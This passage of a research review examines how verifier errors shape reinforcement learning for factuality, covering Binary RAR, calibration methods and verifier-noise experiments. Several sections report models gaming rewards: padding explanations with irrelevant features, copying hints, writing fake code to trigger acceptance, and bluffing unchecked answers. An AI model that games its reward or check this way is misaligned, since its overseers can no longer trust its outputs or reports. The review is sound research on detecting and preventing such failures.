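| Adds "one user in eight" (true) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Adds "one user in five" (false) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Adds "usually causes weight gain" (refuted) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Binary RAR gives the false rate the maximum score, but it is also the only one of the three that scores the true rate above the refuted claim.

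An answer earns no more by stating the false rate than by leaving it out, which is the main reason the lenient default does less harm here than in a reward that averages over claims. If an answer makes three checkable claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the verifier catches every error, the answer passes 73% of the time. Replacing one of the claims with an invented claim that can't be checked raises the pass rate to 81%, but so does deleting the claim.

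A reward that averages over claims, by contrast, would let a model dilute its errors with invented claims. The researchers tried such a reward, the percentage of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict. The model learned to add correct but less relevant statements, and its answers got worse. The researchers don't report that it started inventing claims.

When several answers pass, the KL penalty favours those that the starting model was already more likely to write. The 2026 conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* includes a proof that the method makes answers with errors less likely and preserves the distribution of error-free answers. However, the reward treats an answer as error-free whenever the verifier finds no contradiction.

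A short calculation shows what follows for the metformin question. In the ideal solution of this kind of training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

(old probability) × e^(reward/β)

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β at 0.001, the value for Qwen3-8B, refuted answers practically disappear and the others keep their proportions. Suppose the starting model leaves out the rate in 40% of its answers, gives the true rate in 10%, gives a false rate in 20%, and makes a refuted claim in the other 30%. After ideal training, the first three shares become 57%, 14% and 29%. The false rate is now more common than before, although the reward never favoured it over silence. A reward that required support for every claim would remove the false rate, but it would remove the true one as well.

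Real training doesn't reach this ideal. The researchers stopped early to protect the model's other skills, and a model that learns to leave out doubtful details on one subject may do the same on others.

When the evidence can't contradict an invented rate, an answer earns the same reward for including it as for leaving it out. Adding a reward for detail or completeness, like the rubric in Baichuan-M3's training, would also break this tie, because the invented rate could earn points for completeness without risking a penalty. Binary RAR avoids this by using the KL penalty, not a second reward, to keep answers informative.

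### Fewer unsupported claims, with most correct ones intact

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with Binary RAR and, for comparison, with a continuous reward based on VeriScore, following Chen and colleagues. WildHallucinations has questions about subjects from real chats, many of them obscure. PopQA has short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Measure | Before training | Binary RAR | Continuous reward |
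|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, biographies | 76.2% | 45.8% | 51.7% |
| Unsupported claims, WildHallucinations | 47.6% | 29.2% | 29.5% |
| Wrong answers, PopQA | 71.2% | 26.8% | 43.6% |
| Wrong answers, GPQA | 50.0% | 28.3% | 41.1% |
| AlpacaEval (quality of whole answers) | 54.7 | 53.9 | 42.2 |

The paper's headline figures mix relative changes with percentage-point changes. The 39.3% reduction in hallucinations is relative, from an average of 61.9% in the first two rows to 37.5%. The "44.4% fewer" wrong answers on PopQA is a fall of 44.4 percentage points, so the number of wrong answers fell by 62%. The falls on AlpacaEval are also relative, 1.4% for Binary RAR and 22.8% for the continuous reward.

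The AlpacaEval comparison may be unfair to the continuous reward. The researchers planned to stop training if any measure of general ability fell by more than 10%, yet the published model's decline is well past that limit. They also describe this baseline without mentioning the relevance term, which Chen and colleagues had added to prevent such a decline.

The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6. The number of correct claims fell only slightly, from 8.8 to 8.6, while the number of other claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0.

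On short questions, the model learned to answer "I don't know", which earns a reward of 1 because it contradicts nothing. After training, it gave that answer to 55.2% of PopQA questions. The published rates imply that its share of correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

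### Was the lenient reward hiding inventions?

For long answers, the evaluation was stricter than the reward. It counted a claim as correct only if the retrieved text supported it, so an invented claim that no page mentioned counted as a hallucination. The hallucination rate fell on both sets of long answers. It would have stayed high if the policy had replaced its refuted claims with such inventions.

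The policy almost certainly wrote fewer unresolved claims per biography after training. The 5.0 remaining unsupported claims include both refuted and unresolved ones, so the number of unresolved claims can have risen only if fewer than 5.0 of the original 21.2 were unresolved. The evidence would then have refuted more than three quarters of the original unsupported claims. That is unlikely, because it refuted only one in sixteen of the unsupported claims in VeriScore's hand-labelled sample. A small model probably makes more outright errors about little-known people, but hardly that many more.

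As with Baichuan-M3, some of the claims that disappeared may have been true. The evaluation also doesn't show how many of the 5.0 remaining claims are invented.

### Questions with fewer than three pages

The researchers discarded questions with fewer than three pages because that is often too little evidence for a reliable verdict. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the questions where a lenient verifier has the least evidence to check claims against.

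The filter would affect the professional fields differently. A search for a question about an unpublished trial-court decision or a small private company might return only one or two usable pages, and the filter would then remove the question. The results give little evidence of how a policy would behave after training on such questions.

A question about metformin would easily pass the filter because hundreds of free pages discuss the drug, even though none of them may contain the ten-year rate. So would a question about a large listed company whose consensus earnings estimate is available only to subscribers. Some of the WildChat questions probably had gaps like this, but the long-answer tests cover biographies and general subjects, so the results don't show whether the policy learned to invent rates, doses or estimates.

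Missing sources also weaken the incentive to say "I don't know". Let p be the chance that the policy's answer is right and d the chance that the stored pages contradict a wrong answer. The average reward is then 1 − (1 − p)d for answering and 1 for abstaining. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, abstaining is better by 0.63 when the pages contradict 90% of errors, but only by 0.07 when they contradict 10%. The policy could therefore learn to abstain on celebrities' birthplaces and keep guessing about private companies' revenue. It might instead learn to abstain on every subject when it is unsure, which would be better, but the published tests don't distinguish between these outcomes.

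Outdated pages do more harm under this reward than under one that scores each claim separately. If the stored pages list last year's 401(k) limit, an answer that gives the new limit loses credit for all its other claims too.

The study therefore supports only the conclusion that a lenient reward can reduce unsupported claims when the evidence usually exposes errors, the policy gains nothing by adding claims, and a KL penalty keeps it close to a competent starting model. Developers can meet the last two conditions in any field, but in medicine, law and finance, paywalls and proprietary data prevent them from meeting the first.

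### A rerun with much smaller gains

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with Binary RAR and with the continuous reward, and compared both with their own method. They scored the answers with VeriScore, which also treats unresolved claims as unsupported. The overall score combines the share of supported claims with helpfulness, measured as the number of supported claims relative to a target. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five benchmarks except in the last column.

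| Training | Overall score | Supported share | Helpfulness | Supported share, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 60.2 | 79.4 | 30.7 |
| Continuous reward | 65.2 | 60.3 | 78.0 | 29.7 |
| Binary RAR | 65.8 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 29.6 |
| Calibration method | 69.1 | 70.8 | 73.1 | 45.6 |
| Calibration method with a teacher model | 70.6 | 69.7 | 76.8 | 44.0 |

In the rerun, binary RAR barely changed the overall score. The results conflict most with the original study on biographies, where the share of supported claims fell slightly in the rerun but had risen from 23.8% to 54.2% in the original.

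Differences in the evidence can explain why the starting figures differ. Amatya and colleagues, who did not test Binary RAR, found that checking biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search lowered the supported share by about 20 points. The difference in evidence doesn't explain why the improvement disappeared. Researchers who propose a rival method may tune the older ones less carefully, but the rerun covers five models, and Binary RAR raised the average supported share in only two of them, by at most 2.4 points. It would be safer to treat the 39.3% reduction as a good result under favourable conditions than as what a developer should expect.

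The rerun also compares lenient training, with Binary RAR, and strict training, with the continuous reward. If leniency encouraged models to invent claims, those trained with Binary RAR should have a clearly lower share of supported claims. Their average share was within 2.4 points of that for the continuous reward in all five models, and higher in two. The treatment of unresolved claims therefore made little difference in these tests, though the two rewards also differ in other ways.

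### Learning which thoughts to leave out

The calibration method teaches a model to judge its own reasoning before it answers. Luo and colleagues split the model's reasoning into steps and used VeriScore to find the share of claims in each step that web search supports. They labelled a step "reliable" if that share was above a threshold and "unreliable" otherwise. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to rely only on the reliable steps, and the researchers trained the model on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer. For the result in the last row of the table, a larger model also corrected the smaller one's output.

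For Qwen3-8B, the method with the teacher raised the share of supported claims by 9.5 points and lowered helpfulness by 2.7 points. It also worked on the other models, so there is better evidence for it than for either reward in this comparison.

But the method learns from a strict verifier, so it has the usual drawback of teaching the model to leave out true statements that rest on paywalled papers. The evaluation doesn't show this drawback because it also uses VeriScore.

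Luo and colleagues justify the threshold with a short proof. If a correct statement gains u₁ and a wrong one loses u₂, a model should include a statement when its chance of being right is at least u₂/(u₁ + u₂). If an error loses twice as much as a correct statement gains, the threshold is two thirds. They show that using the verifier's score in place of the true probability loses at most (u₁ + u₂)ε per step, where ε is the largest gap between the two. With good evidence, ε may be small. But when the evidence for a true statement is behind a paywall, the score can be 0 while the probability is close to 1. That puts ε close to 1 and makes the guarantee almost useless.

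### Vague and uncheckable claims

No published study appears to have counted the vague or uncheckable claims a model makes during training with a reward that penalizes only contradicted claims. Two studies did something similar with other rewards.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured vacuous sentences, which they define as those a checker accepts on the basis of the question alone. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Their reward was strict because it was the share of sentences that the supplied passages support.

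| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 6.1% | 74 |
| Support reward | 18.1% | 0.0% | 14 |
| Support reward with KL penalty | 28.5% | 14.7% | 60 |
| Support reward with penalty for copying | 67.4% | 64.5% | 37 |

With the plain reward, the model mostly copied from the passages. When the researchers penalised copying, it wrote empty sentences or declined to answer. Binary RAR also gives full marks to empty sentences, and they are safer than invented claims because no page can contradict them. Vagueness may therefore be a more likely problem than invention. The stable AlpacaEval score suggests vagueness wasn't severe in the original study, but AlpacaEval covers general requests, where a missing dose or deadline would hardly matter.

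*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies the choice between a checkable answer and an uncheckable one. In one task, a model judges whether a computer program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it has to give an input on which the program fails, and it earns r if a checker confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns b without any check, even when it is bluffing and the program is buggy.

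Let p be the starting model's success rate at finding such inputs. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that the model would stay honest if p × r/b was above 1. No run above that threshold ended in bluffing. In most of the conditions they tested, every run collapsed below a certain ratio, although some runs just under 1 recovered because the model got better at finding failures. Raising r too far caused the opposite error, and at a ratio of 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

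Binary RAR gives the same reward for a confirmed claim and an uncheckable one, so r and b are equal and the ratio is p, which is below 1 unless the model is never wrong. This is the same comparison as between p and u in the formula for unresolved claims. By this reasoning, a policy that has to choose between the two kinds should shift towards uncheckable claims.

The argument is weaker for ordinary prose, because the policy can also leave the claim out. Bottman and Oblomkov ran a version on school mathematics in which the unchecked option was "I don't know", and a low ratio pushed the model towards refusing rather than bluffing. The rise in abstentions on PopQA is consistent with that result. A policy will probably bluff rather than abstain when the user's question, or another part of the reward, requires a specific answer, as when a doctor asks for a ten-year rate or an analyst asks for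 a private company's revenue.

Researchers could test this directly using questions whose answers depend on documents they can withhold from the verifier. They could train one copy of a model with those documents in the verifier's collection and another copy without them, then check both copies' answers against the documents. Counting the false details, true details and sentences with no detail would show whether the second copy had learned to invent, abstain or be vague.

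## Training experiments that compare lenient and strict verifier errors

Baichuan-M3 and Binary RAR treat unresolved claims in opposite ways, but they also differ in model, task and evidence, so their results can't show which kind of verifier error does more harm. Researchers can isolate the effect of an error by choosing a task with known answers, making one specific change to the verifier, and comparing the trained policy with one trained using a correct verifier. The verifiers in these experiments had the information they needed, so their errors came from researchers' alterations or poor judgment rather than from paywalled evidence.

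When a verifier cannot resolve a claim, a lenient default accepts it, which rewards a wrong answer if the claim is false (a false acceptance). A strict default rejects it, which withholds the reward from a right answer if the claim is true (a false rejection).

### An access-rule task with exactly known reasons

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used rules that decide whether an AI agent may use a tool. A request to send an email, for example, has ten features, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains personal data. A program checks the rules in order, and the first one that matches allows or blocks the request. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so the researchers could compute the decision for every one.

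The policy reads the rules, a request and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. The exact verifier compares the features cited in the explanation with the smallest sets of features that determine the decision. Suppose a rule blocks any email that sends passwords to a public web domain. Those three features determine the decision whatever the other seven are, so an explanation that cites only them scores 1. An explanation that cites all ten features includes the right three, but only 30% of its citations are relevant. Its score is the harmonic mean of 0.3 and 1, which is 0.46.

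The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, started with a true reward of 0.731 on rules the researchers had kept out of training. Training for 150 steps with the exact verifier raised this to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. The researchers repeated the training with seven types of degraded verifier and scored the results with the exact one. "Misranked pairs" in the table is the chance that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher.

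| Verifier used in training | Average score | Misranked pairs | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Correct | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | Too high | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall: does the explanation cite the relevant features? | Too high | 19% | 0.692 |
| Decision only: does it state the right decision? | Too high | 45% | 0.714 |
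| Merged features: treats similar features as one | Slightly too high | 4% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Missing rule | Too low | 7% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | Too low | 9% | 0.865 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | Too low | 8% | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% | Too low | 19% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% | Too low | 35% | 0.641 |

### Padding under a lenient verifier

The sufficiency verifier gives full marks to an explanation that cites all ten features, because fixing every feature settles the decision. The policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant reasons. In one run, the measured reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Late in training, the policy cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, to explain why the rules had blocked an intern's email. The sufficiency verifier scored this explanation 1.00 and the exact verifier scored it 0.55.

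The explanations became shorter as the number of citations rose, so a check on length would have missed the problem. The trained model also cited too many features on five real access policies that it had not trained on. Its combined score there was the highest of six models, though the lead was within the margin of error and its citations were among the least precise. Real policies have few features, so citing nearly all of them probably lowers the score only slightly.

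Padding could also affect citation checkers. SourceCheckup passes a medical statement if at least one of the cited pages supports it. As a training reward, that rule would encourage a policy to add extra sources, since the rule doesn't penalize irrelevant ones.

### Loss of learning signal

The decision-only verifier did a different kind of harm, mainly by preventing the improvement that an exact verifier would have produced. The policy almost always stated the right decision, so all eight explanations in a group usually earned a reward of 1. The update depends on reward differences within the group, and 137 of the 150 steps had none. True reward ended at 0.714, close to where it started.

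The same thing can happen when the evidence for a figure is behind a paywall. Under either default, an answer with the true figure scores the same as one with a false figure, so the policy can't learn which figure is right.

### Strict errors with very different effects

The verifier with a missing rule sometimes used the wrong decision or the wrong reasons when scoring explanations. By the end of training, its scores were 0.31 and 0.38 below the true reward in the two runs. The true reward still rose to 0.875 and 0.840, about as high as with the exact verifier.

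Strictness alone doesn't explain this result. The verifier misranked only 7% of pairs, and a group-based update depends on how the explanations rank, not on their absolute scores. The verifier that merged similar features scored slightly too high but also did little harm, because it misranked only 4% of pairs. The verifier that misread 15% of features scored too low on average, yet it still reduced the true reward to 0.678 and 0.648.

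Arunkumar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that lenient errors do more damage. In their main experiment, that conclusion depends on how they measure damage. The strict recall verifier and the lenient 15% misreading verifier misranked the same share of pairs, and the final true reward was slightly lower with the strict one. But the researchers multiply the misranking rate by the share of steps that changed the model, which was half for the recall verifier and all for the misreading one. On that measure, lenient errors were 2.3 times as damaging as strict ones, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 7.3.

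### The direction of the damage replicated, but not its size

The researchers then rebuilt the training program and ran it with two models and several technical settings. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward relative to the exact verifier in all ten comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven. However, the losses, which ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, were smaller than the 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers tested several technical explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

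The rebuilt version provides cleaner evidence that lenient errors do more damage than strict ones. The recall verifier lowered true reward by 0.122, while misreading 15% of features lowered it by only 0.018 and 0.012 in two runs. Lenient errors did an estimated 3.2 times as much damage as strict ones, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5, which is too wide for a developer to plan around a specific ratio.

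The policy's ability also mattered. With a weak version of Phi-3.5-mini, the sufficiency verifier did almost no measurable damage (0.017). When the model had longer preparatory training, the damage was 0.087. A developer who tests a lenient reward on a weak model could therefore miss a problem that appears in a better one.

### The opposite finding on grade-school arithmetic

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* that false rejections do more harm than false acceptances. They trained two small Qwen models on grade-school word problems and randomly reversed up to half of the verifier's acceptances and up to half of its rejections. They suggest that false rejections remove useful examples from training, while some false acceptances may keep the model from settling too early.

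Their own fitted curves barely support the asymmetry between lenient and strict errors. The table shows how much accuracy changes, according to the published equations, when the verifier makes only one kind of error.

| Model | 30% of wrong answers accepted | 30% of right answers rejected | 50% of wrong answers accepted | 50% of right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +9 points | +8 points | +5 points | +3 points |
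| 0.5 billion parameters | −6 points | −2 points | −14 points | −10 points |

False rejections are worse than false acceptances for the larger model, by about one or two points, but false acceptances are worse for the smaller one. The equations also imply that the larger model learns better from a faulty verifier than from a perfect one, which could be an artefact of the curve or of running each setting only once.

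A policy can't exploit random errors, which probably explains most of the conflict with the access-rule results. If a verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers at random, a wrong answer earns 0.3 on average and a right one earns 1. If it instead rejects 30% of right answers at random, a right answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0. The gap is 0.7 in both cases, so on average both verifiers push the policy equally strongly towards right answers. A policy can exploit padding because it earns the undeserved reward every time.

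Other experiments with random errors also found small differences in both directions. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model to write code. A verifier that accepted 5% of wrong programs and rejected 50% of right ones gave a best score of 0.896, compared with 0.878 when the researchers swapped the two rates. When they used 15% instead of 5%, the same swap raised the score from 0.860 to 0.886. The researchers conclude that their results don't establish a general preference for either type of error. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite another coding experiment in which false acceptances were somewhat worse than false rejections.

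### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested verifier errors that depend on what the model writes, using addition and subtraction of decimal numbers as the task. When the verifier rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical notation, the model stopped using that notation and eventually did about as well as a model trained with a correct verifier.

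False acceptances did lasting harm. One verifier accepted answers that were close to the right one. Within about 50 training steps, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and the model stopped improving. Another accepted any answer containing the word "python". Gupta and Joshi report that the model began to write fake code with an invented result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. The "python" verifier had accepted few wrong answers at the start, so measuring its error rate before training would not have revealed the danger.

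A verifier can consistently accept some wrong answers without harming training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks, changing only the reward. They report that using test suites that accept some wrong programs inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new tasks by only 0.20. The accepted errors did not become more common over 800 steps, which suggests that training did not teach the model to produce them.

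One reason may be that each faulty test accepts a different mistake. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) examined this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. The verifier always accepted one wrong answer per problem, but the researchers varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. At the start, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When every problem had its own accepted error, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because learning to avoid an answer on one problem also made it rarer on the others. When all 64 problems had the same accepted error, the share averaged 16% at the end of training but varied widely between runs. At a higher learning rate, it rose in all ten runs.

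A lenient default is probably riskier when one habit produces unresolved claims on many questions. An invented Westlaw number could pass on almost any legal question, because free databases often can't look up real ones either, whereas a wrong date in an obscure biography would pass on only one question.

### Weak and strong graders in medicine and science

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied errors that arise in normal use. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with a list of criteria for a good answer. GPT-4o-mini was the weaker verifier and GPT-OSS-120B the stronger one. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the criteria for which the Qwen model had newly earned credit. The researchers counted a credit as incorrect only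 if all three panel members rejected it.

The middle columns show each verifier's errors before this training, as shares of all criteria. The last column shows how much of the newly credited improvement the panel rejected.

| Subject and verifier | False acceptances | False rejections | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weaker | 10.3% | 6.8% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine, stronger | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
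| Science, weaker | 19.8% | 4.4% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science, stronger | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rising shares partly reflect a lack of progress. Once a policy stops improving, few new credits are deserved, so errors make up a larger share of them even if the policy makes no more errors. But the medical policy also got worse on HealthBench, which used neither the training verifier nor the panel. With the weaker verifier, its score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and lost a quarter of the gain by step 450, while with the stronger verifier it kept rising to 0.316.

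The weaker verifier made more errors of both kinds, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of leniency. In 36% of the false acceptances, the answer met only part of a criterion. In another 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer had left out or only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. A claim verifier makes a similar mistake when it accepts "one in five" because a page says "up to 20%".

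Training with a stronger verifier did not fix the problems with the criteria. Judges who had no list of criteria still preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's, which were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### When rising acceptance lowers correctness

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an exact condition for this kind of failure. Let a be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and w the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of all answers that are right is

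a × (1 − w)

Over a short stretch of training, correctness falls when a × (rise in w) is larger than (1 − w) × (rise in a), where a is the share of answers the verifier accepts and w is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of answers and a quarter of those are wrong, so 60% of all answers are right. If a rises by 4 points and w rises by 5, the first change adds about 3 points of correctness and the second removes about 4. Correctness falls to about 59% while the reward goes up.

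In their language model test, the policy had to replace a row of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and errors among the others. The policy learned to copy the hint. The verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer can't detect such errors from the training record alone. Two tasks can produce identical prompts, answers and verdicts even though every accepted answer is right in one task and some are wrong in the other. More verdicts from the same verifier don't help, so the developer needs some outside information about which answers are right.

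Audits provided that information in the digit test. A corrected training method reached 97.2% correctness with true labels for all accepted answers, and 95.2% with labels for a quarter of them. In medicine or law, a developer could get such labels by buying the sources for a sample of claims. The benefit would probably be smaller, because all the wrong answers in the digit test came from one trick, while a developer who learns that the rate claimed for one drug is false learns little about the rate for another.

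### When an unchecked assertion pays better

In the program-checking task that Bottman and Oblomkov used, the model earns a reward of b for an unchecked "correct" and r for a confirmed bug. If its success rate is p, bluffing earns a higher expected reward than honesty when p × r is below b. One of their models started with a success rate of 73.5%, so r would have to be more than 1.36 times b for honesty to earn more.

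Training can move this tipping point, because a model that gets better at finding bugs receives more reward for trying. The researchers tested this on logic puzzles by comparing the real checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate, so the model could not raise its reward per attempt by getting better at the puzzles. Below the tipping point, all nine lottery runs ended in bluffing. Five of the nine matching runs with the real checker also moved towards bluffing at first, but then recovered and ended mostly honest.

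A reward above the tipping point may still seem to fail at first, because a model that learns to call bug-free programs correct also starts calling buggy ones correct. At a ratio of p × r to b of 1.25, one coding model identified only 26% of the buggy programs after ten steps. When the researchers trained it on buggy programs alone, it identified 92%, but it later called every correct program buggy.

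The reward taught the models to bluff, but their internal activity still distinguished the two kinds of logic puzzle. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the classifier still ranked the two kinds of puzzle correctly in 92% to 99% of pairs.

The researchers kept a model honest at a low r by first training it with a high reward for confirmed answers. On the harder puzzles, models with this earlier training gave the honest answer at least 67% of the time. For models without it, the share fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

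Missing evidence would weaken this remedy. Suppose the reward is r for a claim with a confirmed source, b for a claim without a source, and zero for a claim whose source the verifier can't open. If the verifier can open the sources of only 60% of true claims, even a policy that always cites the right source gets confirmation only 60% of the time. It would get a higher average reward by leaving out the source unless r is at least 1.67 times b. The policy could instead move to subjects with free sources, an option it doesn't have in the program-checking task.

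### From altered verifiers to missing evidence

Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers to choose strict errors over lenient ones if they can't avoid both. This advice is only partly useful for missing evidence. The verifier with a missing rule did no harm because it still ranked 93% of pairs correctly. A strict default can misrank many more pairs, since it puts an answer with a true but paywalled figure below one that omits it.

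Before training, a developer can have experts with access to the paid sources rank pairs of answers from the intended field, then count how often the verifier prefers the worse answer under each default. The access-rule results suggest that this count predicts the damage better than the average score does. They don't predict the size of the damage, because the models were small and the damage varied so much between implementations. The wider literature also covers a narrow range of models. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

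False rejections had a mild effect in the decimal task, where the model could write the same correct number in another notation. That result is less likely to carry over to medicine, because a paywalled rate stays unresolved in any wording and the policy can avoid the penalty only by leaving it out. Egashira and colleagues also tested a verifier that rejected every correct answer in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. A medical policy under a strict default could similarly shift to claims that the verifier can confirm from free pages.

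The formula from Moya and colleagues also needs a term for right answers that the verifier rejects, because it assumes there are none. Suppose that out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 50 right and 10 wrong ones and rejects 20 right ones for lack of evidence. After training, it accepts 60 right and 5 wrong ones and rejects 5 right ones, and the policy declines to answer more often. The training record would show that acceptance rose from 60 to 65 and accepted errors halved, but not that the number of right answers fell from 70 to 65.
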